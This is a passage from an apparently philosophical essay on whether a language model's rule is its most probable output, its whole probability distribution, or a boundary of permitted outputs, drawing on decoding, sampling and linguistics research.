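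Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the models, but *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) blames the mode. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models that translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. The samples resembled human translations fairly well in length and choice of words, and when an empty translation appeared among the 1,000, it usually appeared only once. But the models spread their probability over an enormous number of translations. For sentences similar to the training text, 1,000 samples covered between 16 and 58 percent of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. For Nepali and Sinhala sentences from other sources, they covered less than 1 percent. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode of such a distribution is "essentially arbitrary".

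*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the point with a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The most probable series of flips is all heads, and someone who saw only that series would conclude that the coin never lands tails. For 100 flips, though, the probability of all heads is about 3 in 10 quadrillion, and nearly every series contains around 70 heads.

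Yoshida and colleagues later searched for the modes of larger models, using 1,000 instructions. The mode of LLaMA-7B, a model trained only to predict text, was an empty reply for 70.7 percent of the instructions. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16 and 7.7 percent. The further training made empty modes much less common, but Alpaca's mode was sometimes a placeholder meaning "no output", and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt.

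Better training would not necessarily solve the problem. Yoshida and colleagues suppose that a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and that a tiny share of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. If that share is above about 8 in 10³⁰, a perfectly trained model must give a bad output more probability than any single good abstract. Yet samples from the same model would almost never be bad. If there were only 20 good outputs, as when translating a simple sentence, the bad examples would have to make up a third of the data to have the same effect.

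These were small models by 2026 standards, but more recent experiments also count against identifying the rule with the most probable whole text. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested models from the Qwen and Olmo families on mathematics, science, medicine, code and following instructions. Across different questions, the more probable answers were usually more often correct, which mostly means that a model tends to be right on the questions where its answers are probable. But among 32 answers to the *same* question, the correlation between probability and correctness centred on zero, with mathematics a partial exception. A theory that identifies the rule with the most probable text requires a positive correlation among answers to the same question, because a rule has to distinguish between them.

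The most probable final answer is correct more often than the most probable text. Ji and colleagues tested the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of competition-style problems. Picking the most probable of 32 sampled texts gave the right answer 68.4 percent of the time, while picking the most common final answer among 16 texts gave it 78.9 percent.

The greedy text can degenerate too. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to open reasoning models. They counted a response as looping if it repeated some run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, one small model looped in 30 percent of its responses, while the larger model whose outputs it was trained on looped in 4 percent. Most providers of reasoning models recommend sampling at a fairly high temperature to prevent loops. If the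 greedy text were the model's rule, the rule for some of these problems would be to repeat the same text over and over.

### Eighty texts at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the decoder always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. Horace He tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) by running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

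The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add several numbers can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so a user's output depends on how busy the server is. Horace He found that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, which many engineers blamed for the nondeterminism, hardly matters when a model generates text. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change as well.

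He then rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for a later version.

The experiment is weaker evidence against the view than the figure of 80 makes it appear. Defenders of the view can say that the rule is the output that would be most probable if the network's arithmetic were exact, and that rounding is a real case of outside interference. But they must accept that in a near tie the rule depends on a tiny difference in score. It would be odd to call "New York City" a slip because "Queens, New York" scored very slightly higher, since both correctly describe where Feynman was born.

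Users of some leading models cannot obtain the greedy text, although it still exists in principle. The Amazon Web Services page *Claude Fable 5* states that the temperature for that model must be 1.0 or unset, and Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave the setting out. Users can still estimate the most probable final answer by asking the same question many times, which is another practical advantage of that version of the view.

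### Tasks with several correct outputs

Many tasks have more than one correct output, but the mode is a single output. Suppose a model is asked for a prime number below 10 and gives 2, 3, 5 and 7 a probability of 0.19 each and 9 a probability of 0.24. The mode is 9, which is wrong, although the model gives a prime 76 percent of the time. Even if the mode were 7, the view would imply that 2, 3 and 5 are mistakes. Eikema and Aziz make a similar criticism of using the mode for translation. Using the mode amounts to scoring by exact match, yet translation evaluators generally accept that a sentence has several good translations.

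A defender might group outputs that give the same answer, such as "7", "seven" and "The answer is 7", and add their probabilities together. This handles differences in wording, but it doesn't help with the primes, because 2 and 7 are different answers. We could group them as correct answers, but we would already need the rule to decide which answers are correct.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces exact matching with degrees of similarity. We draw a set of samples and choose the one that is most similar, on average, to all of them. An empty translation does badly because it doesn't resemble the other samples. In Eikema and Aziz's experiments, the method scored about as well as the usual approximate search for the mode, and better for Nepali and Sinhala. But it still selects one output and doesn't settle the status of the other good ones. A person also has to supply the measure of similarity.

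One can also ask the model about each candidate separately. If its most probable reply to "Is 3 a prime below 10?" is yes, then 3 is permitted, and the same test applies to the other numbers. This gives the right kind of result, but it requires a different view, on which the rule is a boundary between permitted and excluded outputs.

The view is easiest to defend if it is restricted to questions with a single answer. Eikema and Aziz accept that choosing the mode, the most probable output, makes intuitive sense when a distribution is sharply peaked. Yoshida and colleagues found that most of the instructions for which LLaMA's mode was not empty asked for a fact with one right answer, which fits this restriction well. Addition questions also have one right answer, so the restricted view still applies to 68 + 57, but it leaves out translation, conversation and most of what people use language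 models for.

### When the mode is wrong

If 115 were the model's most probable answer, this view would face the same difficulty as Warren's account, because 115 would be correct by the model's rule and 125 would be a mistake.

Defenders can accept this, because the rule a model follows need not be the rule we want it to follow. A model that prefers the answer without the carry on every sum may well be following a different rule, though we can still call 115 wrong by the standard of addition.

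This is much less convincing for an isolated error. Suppose the model's most probable output is the correct sum for 9,999 of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, but is 115 instead of 125 for the remaining pair, 68 and 57. Its rule would then be "add, except that 68 + 57 is 115". Defining the rule by the most probable output seemed attractive partly because it excluded that rule, but in this case the definition requires it. A model that always decodes greedily also could never break a rule defined by its greedy output, so the argument from error applies here too.

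Training can make a wrong output the most probable one even when the data favour the right output. Pipis and colleagues prove this for a simple case with n kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. In every situation, the training data contain the correct step with probability 1 − p and the same easy step, such as repeating an earlier remark, with probability p. A learner that can't tell the situations apart fits the data best by giving the easy step a probability of p and each correct step (1 − p) ÷ n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy step gets 0.30 and each correct step gets 0.14. The easy step is then the learner's most probable output in every situation, although the data favour the correct step by 70 to 30. We would have to appeal to the training data, instead of the model's most probable output, to call the correct step the rule.

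A more promising defence is to pool the model's answers to several versions of a question. We could ask for 68 + 57, for 57 + 68 and for "sixty-eight plus fifty-seven", add up the probabilities for each answer, and take the answer with the highest total. An isolated error on one version would then count as a slip. However, somebody has to decide which questions are versions of the same one. Treating 57 + 68 and 68 + 57 as the same question makes sense if "+" stands for addition, but not if it stands for a function where order matters, such as subtraction. Pooling also wouldn't remove an error that the model makes on every version, and some wrong answers persist however often we sample.

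The decision-theoretic argument for the mode has a similar gap. It shows that the mode is the best guess at the right answer for someone who trusts the model's probabilities. But a guess can be right or wrong only if something else determines the right answer, and on this view the mode itself determines it.

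## The view that the rule is the whole distribution

Greedy decoding uses very little of what a network computes. For 68 + 57, it prints 125 whether that answer has a probability of 0.90 or 0.51. Some people think this difference is part of the rule. They hold that the rule is the whole distribution, and that a model follows it by producing each output at a rate that matches its probability.

### What training rewards

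The first stage of training supports this view. For each token in the training text, the training program computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. It then adjusts the network to lower the average penalty. Suppose that after certain words the text continues with "tea" 70 percent of the time and "coffee" 30 percent of the time. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average of 0.76. If a model gives "coffee" a probability of zero, its average penalty is infinite. "Tea" is the most probable token in all three models, but training favours the one that matches the frequencies in the text.

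This argument is weaker for the later stages of training, in which developers reward preferred answers instead of matching the frequencies of a text.

The view also avoids two problems with treating the mode as the rule. The network's distribution is the same whether the decoder samples from it or always takes the most probable token, so the rule doesn't depend on the decoding method. If a model asked for a prime below 10 varies its answer among 2, 3, 5 and 7, all four accord with its rule, not only the most probable one.

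### Rules that only a distribution can keep

Some rules seem to require a distribution. Suppose someone tells a model to say heads half the time and tails otherwise, then asks it for an answer 100 separate times. No single answer breaks this instruction, but 70 heads would be strong evidence that the model isn't following it. The number of heads in 100 fair flips has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so 70 heads is four standard deviations above the average. A fair coin produces 70 or more heads in about one in 25,000 runs of 100 flips.

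If the rule is to say heads with a probability of one half, 70 heads in 100 answers doesn't strictly break it, because a fair coin can land that way. A probability other than one half does break it, and researchers can often read a model's probabilities directly instead of estimating them from counts. The instruction could also mean a quota of 50 heads in every 100 answers. A model that alternated between heads and tails would meet that quota, but its answers would be predictable.

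Predictability matters when the model has an opponent. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers on each request, chosen with equal probability. An attacker who knows the patrol's habits will attack the server it inspects least. If the patrol follows the instruction, the attack succeeds 75 percent of the time, the lowest rate any policy can achieve. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70 percent of the time and server D 0.1 percent of the time, so an attack on D would succeed 99.9 percent of the time. The instruction allowed each individual inspection, so the model's mistake was in how often it chose each server.

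The view that the rule is the most probable output cannot account for an instruction to inspect four servers with equal probability, because no single server is the most probable. Always inspecting the same server would be the worst possible patrol.

### Can models follow instructed probabilities?

Recent studies agree that language models are bad at this. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, several sets of probabilities and asked for one answer per call, 200 times each:

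| Instructed probabilities | What the model answered |
|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | A every time |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | The first option 98% of the time |
| Options 1 and 5 at 50% each, options 2 to 4 never | Option 1 every time |

In the last case the model followed the part of the instruction that excluded options 2 to 4 but not the part about frequencies. The stated probabilities did affect its output, since swapping those of A and B in the first case changed its answer from A to B. It could also describe the 70/30 distribution correctly when asked to. Raising the temperature would not have solved the problem, because for some instructions the scores of the top two tokens differed by 14 or more. Jang and colleagues calculate that turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and the service allowed a maximum of 2.

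Newer models behave much the same way. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise, using nine probabilities from 1 to 99 percent. When the two probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the more likely letter every time, and GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 answers. Perfect compliance would have produced about 166 such answers.

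Written reasoning made choices more deterministic in the three models that could run with or without it. Showing the models their previous answers led two of them, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, to fill quotas. With probabilities of one half, all 48 of Gemma 4's sequences of ten choices contained exactly five of each letter. Independent draws would produce about 12 such sequences on average.

A tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 largely solved the problem. With it, the average error of the three commercial models fell from 15–19 percentage points to 2–3, about what chance alone would produce at that sample size. The models could turn a random number into the right choice, so they lacked a source of randomness they could control.

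*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) quotes an example of a Llama 3.1 model reasoning without one. The model had to answer 1 with a probability of 0.75 and 0 otherwise. It proposed flipping a fair coin three times and answering 0 only if all three flips were heads, which would give 1 a probability of 0.875. It then assumed that the flips had come up tails, heads, tails.

Models do somewhat better when they produce many draws in one response, because later draws can compensate for earlier ones. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions. With 1,000 draws in a single response, the best model passed a statistical test on 40 percent of the distributions and the median model on 7 percent. With 1,000 separate calls, 10 of the 11 models passed it on none of them.

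The later stages of training seem to make the problem worse. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared models before and after instruction tuning, and in all 15 usable pairs the tuned model chose random numbers less uniformly. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, OLMo3-7B-Think gave 69 percent of its probability to the digit 3, while the base version gave every digit between 5 and 14 percent. Jang and colleagues found the same pattern in three families of models, although the base versions were not reliable samplers either.

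We can call these results failures only because the instruction was a rule about a distribution and the models broke it, so they don't show that such a rule is impossible.

### Variable rules in linguistics

Linguists have argued for decades about whether a rule of grammar can include probabilities. English speakers often drop the final consonant of words like "fist" and "cold". They drop it more often in some contexts than in others, and less often when it marks the past tense, as in "rolled". A rule that only makes the consonant optional leaves out these differences in frequency.

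William Labov introduced variable rules in 1969 to describe such patterns. His case was the speech of Black residents of South Harlem, who sometimes shortened and sometimes dropped forms of "to be", as in "he's tired" and "he tired". In 1974 Henrietta Cedergren and David Sankoff restated variable rules as models of probability, using data from Panamanian Spanish. Sankoff and Labov (1979), in *On the Uses of Variable Rules*, give the version that later became standard, in which p is the probability that the rule applies:

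ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a baseline + the effect of each feature of the context

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline score for dropping the consonant is 0, a following consonant adds 1, and a past-tense ending subtracts 1.5. The probability of dropping it is then 0.73 before a consonant, 0.18 in a past-tense ending, and 0.38 when both apply. Softmax performs the same calculation when there are only two tokens, so a language model is in this respect a very large set of variable rules. The calculations match because the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their scores.

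The frequencies are systematic. A pause after the word makes New Yorkers more likely to drop the consonant, much as a following consonant does, but Philadelphians drop it less often before a pause than before a vowel. Speakers in both cities use the full and the shortened forms, so a list of permitted forms would miss this difference. The pattern also seems to be shared by the community. Researchers recorded one Philadelphian for a whole day, and the results closely matched those from 19 others recorded for an hour or two each.

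Critics object that such frequencies belong to the use of language and not to its grammar. In Chomsky's terms, a grammar describes competence, or what speakers know, whereas frequencies describe performance, which also depends on memory, attention and what people want to talk about. Paul Kay and Chad McDaniel made a version of this objection to variable rules in 1979. Frederick Newmeyer defended the distinction against several newer theories, including probabilistic ones, in *Grammar is Grammar and Usage is Usage* (2003).

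Sankoff and Labov reply that probabilistic grammars are a natural extension of ordinary ones. An ordinary rule is the extreme case in which the probability is 0 or 1. A probabilistic grammar still defines which sentences belong to the language and also predicts how often they occur.

This answers the charge that a probabilistic grammar is incoherent, and the evidence from Philadelphia makes it hard to dismiss the frequencies as accidents of performance. But that evidence doesn't show that the frequencies are rules in the sense of a standard of correctness. A Philadelphian who drops more consonants than the neighbours may sound like an outsider without mispronouncing any word. A pronunciation is incorrect when it falls outside the possible forms, which the other part of the grammar defines. A language model's softmax probabilities don't define a set of possible forms, because softmax gives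 every token a probability above zero.

### The objection that nothing is a slip

The main objection to this view is that if a model's whole distribution is its rule, every output with a probability above zero accords with the rule. Our model would then be following its rule when it answered 68 + 57 with 115 or 5, and the model asked for a prime would be following its rule when it answered 9.

Unusual frequencies would not be a mistake either. If the model printed 5 in 200 out of 1,000 draws, the run would be extremely improbable, but the distribution would still give 5 a probability of 0.03. If further training raised that probability to 0.50, the model would have a new rule and follow it perfectly. Kripke's argument from error therefore applies fully to this view, whereas the view that the rule is the mode at least allowed a sampled output to be wrong.

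The view can't be defended by saying that correctness comes in degrees, with less probable outputs being less correct. This fails for outputs of different lengths, because a good translation of 20 tokens may have a probability of only 0.0008, which would make it far less correct than answering 5 to 68 + 57. It also fails when there are many good outputs. If a model chose evenly among a thousand good names for a cat, each would have a probability of 0.001, but that wouldn't make any of them a worse answer.

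### Rules about distributions and rules read off them

A better reply distinguishes a rule about a distribution from a rule read off one. "Say heads half the time" is a rule about a distribution. It sets a target that the model's probabilities can match or miss. A rule read off a distribution uses whatever probabilities the model has as the standard.

*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that a small Qwen model, asked to flip a coin that lands heads with a probability of 0.005, gave heads a probability of 0.678. If the model's distribution is its rule, then the rule is to say heads 67.8 percent of the time, and the model follows it perfectly. If the rule is the instruction, the model is badly wrong, and only this description explains why anyone would want to correct it.

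Correcting it is harder than correcting wrong sums, because each draw of heads or tails is valid. Arabi and colleagues had the model produce 64 answers to the same request and scored each one by comparing it with the others:

score = 2 × (target probability of the answer − its share of the other answers)

Suppose the target is heads half the time. If 70 percent of the other answers are heads, another heads scores 2 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.4, while a tails scores +0.4. If only 30 percent of the others are heads, heads scores +0.4. The score measures whether the model produces an answer too often or too rarely, not whether the answer is right or wrong. After training with this method, the model gave heads a probability of 0.041 for the coin with a target of 0.005. Its error fell by 36 percent on five types of distribution that it had not seen in training.

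Rules about distributions allow for mistakes, and ordinary rules can be stated in the same form. The rule for addition requires a probability of 1 for 125 and 0 for every other output. The model's probability of 0.07 for 115 departs from this requirement, and each 115 it prints is a mistake.

However, this reply keeps the idea that a rule can concern a distribution only by giving up the idea that the model's own distribution is the rule. The standard is now a target distribution, which something other than the model's own distribution has to determine. In the coin experiments, a person specified the target in the prompt. Nobody has told our model to answer 115 in 7 percent of cases, so we have no comparable reason to treat its probabilities for 68 + 57 as a target.

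A defender could say that the target is the distribution of the training text. A model would then make a mistake whenever its probabilities differed from the frequencies in that text. But if 7 percent of the people who wrote down this sum had forgotten to carry, a probability of 0.07 for 115 would be right, and a model that always answered 125 would break the rule.

The target could instead come from the model's own descriptions. GPT-4o answered A every time but described the 70/30 distribution correctly, so it had a disposition that conflicted with its answers. On Jackman's approach, which uses all of a speaker's dispositions together, this conflict could help make the answers mistaken. But we would still need a reason to trust the description over the answers, which is the question Guardo asks about any privileged set of dispositions. And if the description takes priority, the rule is no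 longer the distribution over answers.

### What a distribution treats as normal

A defender of the view might still hope to find a standard inside the distribution, since a model's outputs may reflect how things should be as well as how often they happen. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, in separate conversations, for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind for various quantities. For the hours of television a person watches in a day, the answers were 3.36, 1.85 and 3.25, averaged over ten runs. In this early version of the study, the first number lay on the ideal side of the average in 24 of 36 categories, which would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time. The result was similar at temperature zero, so sampling randomness doesn't explain it.

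A tendency to answer with a number near 3, whatever the question, would explain these figures about as well. In 25 of the 36 categories, the first number was between 2.45 and 3.8. GPT-4 gave 3.2 for hours of sleep in a night and 3.7 for calories in a day. The calorie answer counts as a drift towards the ideal because the reported ideal, 2,000, was below the reported average, 2,400. A model that answered 3 to every question would have landed on the ideal side in 26 categories, two more than GPT-4.

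A further experiment avoids this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called glubbing and gave the model 100 people's weekly hours, which averaged about 45, with a grade for each. In some prompts more hours earned better grades, and in others fewer hours did. The model reported the average accurately, but when asked for the number that came to mind, it gave one shifted towards the hours with better grades. This is more convincing evidence that values influence what a model produces. It still doesn't give us a standard for the outputs, because the researchers told the model there was no correct answer.

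Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, proposes a more general measure of what a model treats as normal. People first choose a feature they care about and score every possible text from 0 to 1 for how fully it has that feature. The model's default is the expected score over all the ways it could continue from a given point:

default = the sum, over all continuations, of probability × score

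Rios-Sialer chooses the average over the mode, the median and the greedy text, mainly because it is easy to estimate. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 201 short love stories about a nurse. Its default was 0.73 for a female nurse and 0.02 for a male one. When the story had to continue from "the nurse and his partner", the default for a male nurse rose to 0.87.

This measure uses the whole distribution and shows how far any output departs from the default. But a departure is not necessarily a mistake, and Rios-Sialer often wants models to depart more. The default may not even match a possible output. If half of a model's texts are fully toxic and half are not toxic at all, its default toxicity is 0.5, which none of its texts has. Similarly, the average of our model's answers to 68 + 57 is 120.7, which it never prints. We could instead score each answer by whether it is the correct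 sum, which would give a default of 0.90. But the scorer would then have to do the addition, so the rule would come from the scorer and not from the distribution.

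## The view that the rule is a boundary between permitted and excluded outputs

The rule for naming a prime below 10 permits 2, 3, 5 and 7, in any proportion, and excludes every other answer. On the boundary view, rules in general determine which outputs are allowed but not how often each one occurs, and a slip is an output that isn't allowed. Addition is the special case in which each question has only one permitted answer.

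The view handles two cases that were problems for rival views. A model that varies its answers among the four primes makes no mistakes, although at most one of the four can be its single most probable output. An answer of 9 is a mistake, even though 9 has a probability above zero and so accords with the model's whole distribution. The view does worse with rules about frequencies. A patrol that inspects one server 70 percent of the time breaks an instruction to choose evenly among four, even though each inspection is permitted. A defender could treat a run of 1,000 inspections as one output, but would have no obvious place to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable runs.

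The best-known version of the view comes from linguistics. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky treated a language as a set of sentences and a grammar as a device that generates all the grammatical sequences of words and none of the ungrammatical ones. Such a grammar contains no probabilities. Speakers don't need a firm opinion about every case, because Chomsky started from clear sentences and clear non-sentences and used the simplest grammar that got those right to classify the doubtful ones.

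### Drawing a line through probabilities

Softmax gives every possible text a probability above zero, so the distribution's support, which is the set of outputs with nonzero probability, can't separate permitted outputs from excluded ones. The boundary has to be set at some probability above zero.

*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) defines such a boundary for formal languages, which are sets of strings specified by an exact rule. Its example is strings of nested brackets, where "([])" belongs to the language but "([)]" doesn't, because the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open. A string is inside the boundary if the model gives each of its tokens a probability of at least some chosen threshold, ε, given the tokens before it. The model generates a language if, for some ε above zero, the strings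 inside the boundary are exactly the strings of that language.

The threshold applies to single tokens because a long string has a tiny probability even if every token in it is a likely one.

By this definition, a distribution can encode a rule exactly. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues proved that recurrent networks, an older type of language model, can use very little memory to generate the language of brackets nested up to a fixed depth. For 100,000 kinds of bracket nested at most three deep, one of their constructions needs 150 hidden units, the numbers in which the network stores what it has read. A naive construction would need about 10²⁰. These proofs concern what a network can represent, but Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues also trained networks on samples of bracket strings and found that they generalised well.

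However, the definition doesn't settle which threshold to use. As Hewitt and colleagues note, any distribution generates several languages as the threshold varies, and with softmax a low enough threshold lets in every string. For our model's answers to 68 + 57, three thresholds give three different rules:

| Threshold | Permitted answers |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 125 |
| 0.05 | 125 and 115 |
| 0.01 | 125, 115 and 5 |

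A defender can reply that the exact threshold doesn't matter if a wide gap in probability separates the permitted tokens from the excluded ones. If a bracket model gives every permitted token at least 0.1 and every other token less than one in a million, all the thresholds in between produce the same language. This criterion is sensible, and we can apply it without knowing the rule in advance.

Placing the boundary at the widest gap in probability gives the wrong result for our model. The answer 125 is about 13 times as probable as 115, and 115 is about twice as probable as 5. But 5 may be thousands of times as probable as the next token on the list, so the widest gap comes after 5 and all three answers fall inside the boundary. In other cases no threshold works. Our earlier model gave 9 a probability of 0.24 and each prime 0.19, so any threshold that includes the primes also includes 9.

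### A true distribution plus smoothing

There is a reason to expect a gap in ordinary text. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe a model's distribution over the next token as a mixture of two others:

model's probability of a token = λ × its true probability + (1 − λ) × its smoothing probability

The training text is drawn from the true distribution, which gives many tokens a probability of zero. The smoothing distribution is almost uniform over the whole vocabulary. The number λ is close to 1, say at least 0.8, and can vary with the preceding text.

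The smoothing makes sense because the training penalty is infinite if a token appears that the model gave a probability of zero. Learning exactly which tokens are impossible after every possible text is very hard, so giving every token a little probability is a simple way to avoid huge penalties.

If this is right, decoders that trim improbable tokens are meant to undo the smoothing. Ideally, they would keep exactly the tokens that have nonzero probability under the true distribution.

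The smoothing model also limits how probable an excluded token can be. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, λ is at least 0.8, and no token's smoothing probability is more than 10 percent above an even share. A token outside the true support then gets at most 0.2 × 1.1 ÷ 50,000, or about 4 in a million, so any token with a higher probability must be permitted.

This suggests a simple decoder called epsilon-sampling, which keeps every token with a probability above a fixed ε, such as 0.0003. The common method instead keeps the smallest group of tokens holding 95 percent of the probability, which can exclude good continuations. After "My name", GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so the common method allows only "is", even though "My name was" is also good English. Epsilon-sampling allows other continuations too.

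But epsilon-sampling fails after "The". Thousands of words can follow "The", so most of them have a very low probability. If 10,000 words were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.0001, and a threshold of 0.0003 would exclude them all. Hewitt, Manning and Liang therefore propose eta-sampling, which lowers the threshold when the probability is widely spread:

threshold = the smaller of ε and √ε × e^(−h)

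Here h is the entropy of the distribution, which measures how spread out it is, and e^(−h) is the probability that each token would have in an even distribution with the same entropy. Suppose ε is 0.0009, so √ε is 0.03. For 10,000 equally likely words, e^(−h) is 0.0001, so the threshold drops to 0.000003 and all the words stay in. After "My name" the distribution is so concentrated that the threshold remains 0.0009. When people compared the endings of long documents written by GPT-2, they preferred eta-sampling in 53 percent of cases and the common method in 40 percent.

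Fixed thresholds such as 0.0003 and 0.0009 are much higher than 4 in a million, so they may well exclude some tokens that the true distribution permits. Finlayson and Koller (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that, in general, a threshold can guarantee that every token it keeps has a true probability above zero only by also discarding some permitted tokens. They also use a known source of error in softmax models to prove, without a threshold, that certain tokens are permitted.

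### True to the text, or true to the rule?

The smoothing equation has the same form as the equation we used to fit any rule to our model, with λ replacing 1 minus the slip rate. That equation allowed slips to follow any distribution, so we could count even 125 as a slip from quus. Requiring the noise to be nearly even removes most of this freedom. To fit quus, slips would have to produce 125 about 93 percent of the time, which is far from an even spread over 50,000 tokens.

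The same requirement also means that 115 can't be a slip. Smoothing can explain a probability of about 4 in a million, but our model gives 115 a probability of 70,000 in a million and 5 a probability of 30,000 in a million. According to the smoothing model, both answers must therefore belong to the true distribution, meaning the distribution of text that people write. This is plausible for 115, because people do forget to carry, and some of their mistakes end up in training text. A common mistake is permitted because the boundary separates what people write from what they never write.

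Hewitt, Manning and Liang found a related problem when they gave GPT-2 a prompt that listed countries with their capitals. The common method allowed only the correct capital as the next word, while epsilon-sampling and eta-sampling also allowed continuations that broke the pattern. They suggest that the common method may be better for answering questions. So a decoder that is good at finding the boundary of ordinary text can still allow outputs that break the rule for a particular question.

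### How small leaks add up

Even if we knew exactly where the boundary was, a model that samples from its full distribution would sometimes cross it. Suppose that at each step 0.1 percent of the probability lies on excluded tokens. The chance that a text of 1,000 tokens contains none of them is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. The table gives this chance for other rates and lengths.

| Probability outside at each step | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
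|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.001% | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A model can therefore stay within the boundary at 999 steps out of 1,000 and still break the rule in 63 percent of its 1,000-token texts. This is consistent with the view, because the boundary doesn't depend on how often the model crosses it. But whether the model breaks the rule rarely depends on whether we count tokens or texts.

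Producing one excluded word can also lead to more. Hewitt, Manning and Liang illustrate this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four words in its training text. Without smoothing, its text is coherent over short stretches. If we mix in a uniform distribution, the model will eventually produce a word that never followed the previous four. It then has no counts for the new sequence, so only the uniform distribution remains, and the text turns into a string of unrelated words. Neural networks are less affected because they can generalise from similar contexts, but their probabilities may also become less reliable after an excluded word.

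If trimming removes every excluded token, the model can no longer produce excluded outputs. The outputs then have an exact boundary, but it depends on someone's choice of decoder, which raises Guardo's question of why that choice should determine the rule. Under the smoothing model, trimming is an attempt to estimate a boundary that already exists in the training text, which is a better answer than we had for greedy decoding. This answer justifies the choice of decoder only if the rule is to write what people might write.

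### Grammar as a test case

Grammar is a better test of the boundary view than arithmetic. A language permits an enormous number of sentences, and some are far more common than others for reasons unrelated to grammar. If a probability threshold could mark the rule, every grammatical sentence would be more probable than every ungrammatical one.

In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), Chomsky argued that word statistics do not separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. He considered models that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words, using frequencies from a sample of English. If we ranked all strings of a given length by how closely they approximate English statistically, he argued, both kinds would be scattered throughout the list. *Syntactic Structures* (1957) repeats the argument.

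These models can't distinguish "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse, because probably no two neighbouring words in either string had occurred together before. English speakers read the first with the normal intonation of a sentence and the second with a falling intonation on each word, like a list. Using more preceding words makes the models' output look more like English, because longer stretches of it are likely to come straight from the sample. But it also makes them exclude more grammatical sentences as improbable, while still admitting vast numbers of ungrammatical strings.

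Modern language models don't just count word sequences, so this argument doesn't apply to them directly. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) give an argument that does apply in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* Grammatical sentences have no maximum length, so there are infinitely many of them. If a model gives an ungrammatical string a probability of one in a trillion, at most a trillion strings can be at least that probable, because the probabilities of all complete strings add up to no more than 1. Infinitely many grammatical sentences must therefore be less probable than that string, so no threshold on the probability of whole strings can perfectly separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones.

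A threshold for each token avoids this problem, but common mistakes can still pass it. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the sentence "The key to the cabinets are on the table". The verb should be "is", to agree with "key", but people often make this mistake when a plural noun comes just before the verb. After "The key to the cabinets", then, "are" may be more probable than many grammatical continuations. A threshold low enough to allow the rarer grammatical words would also allow "are".

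We could instead ask the model which sentences are grammatical, just as we could ask whether 9 is a prime. We could then count a probable output as a slip if the model labels it ungrammatical when asked. But Hu and colleagues object that this method underestimates what models have learned. A model could have learned the structure of English perfectly and still be unable to answer because it had never seen the word "grammatical". We would also need a reason to trust the model's answers about grammar over its other outputs when the two conflict.

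### The dispute over minimal pairs
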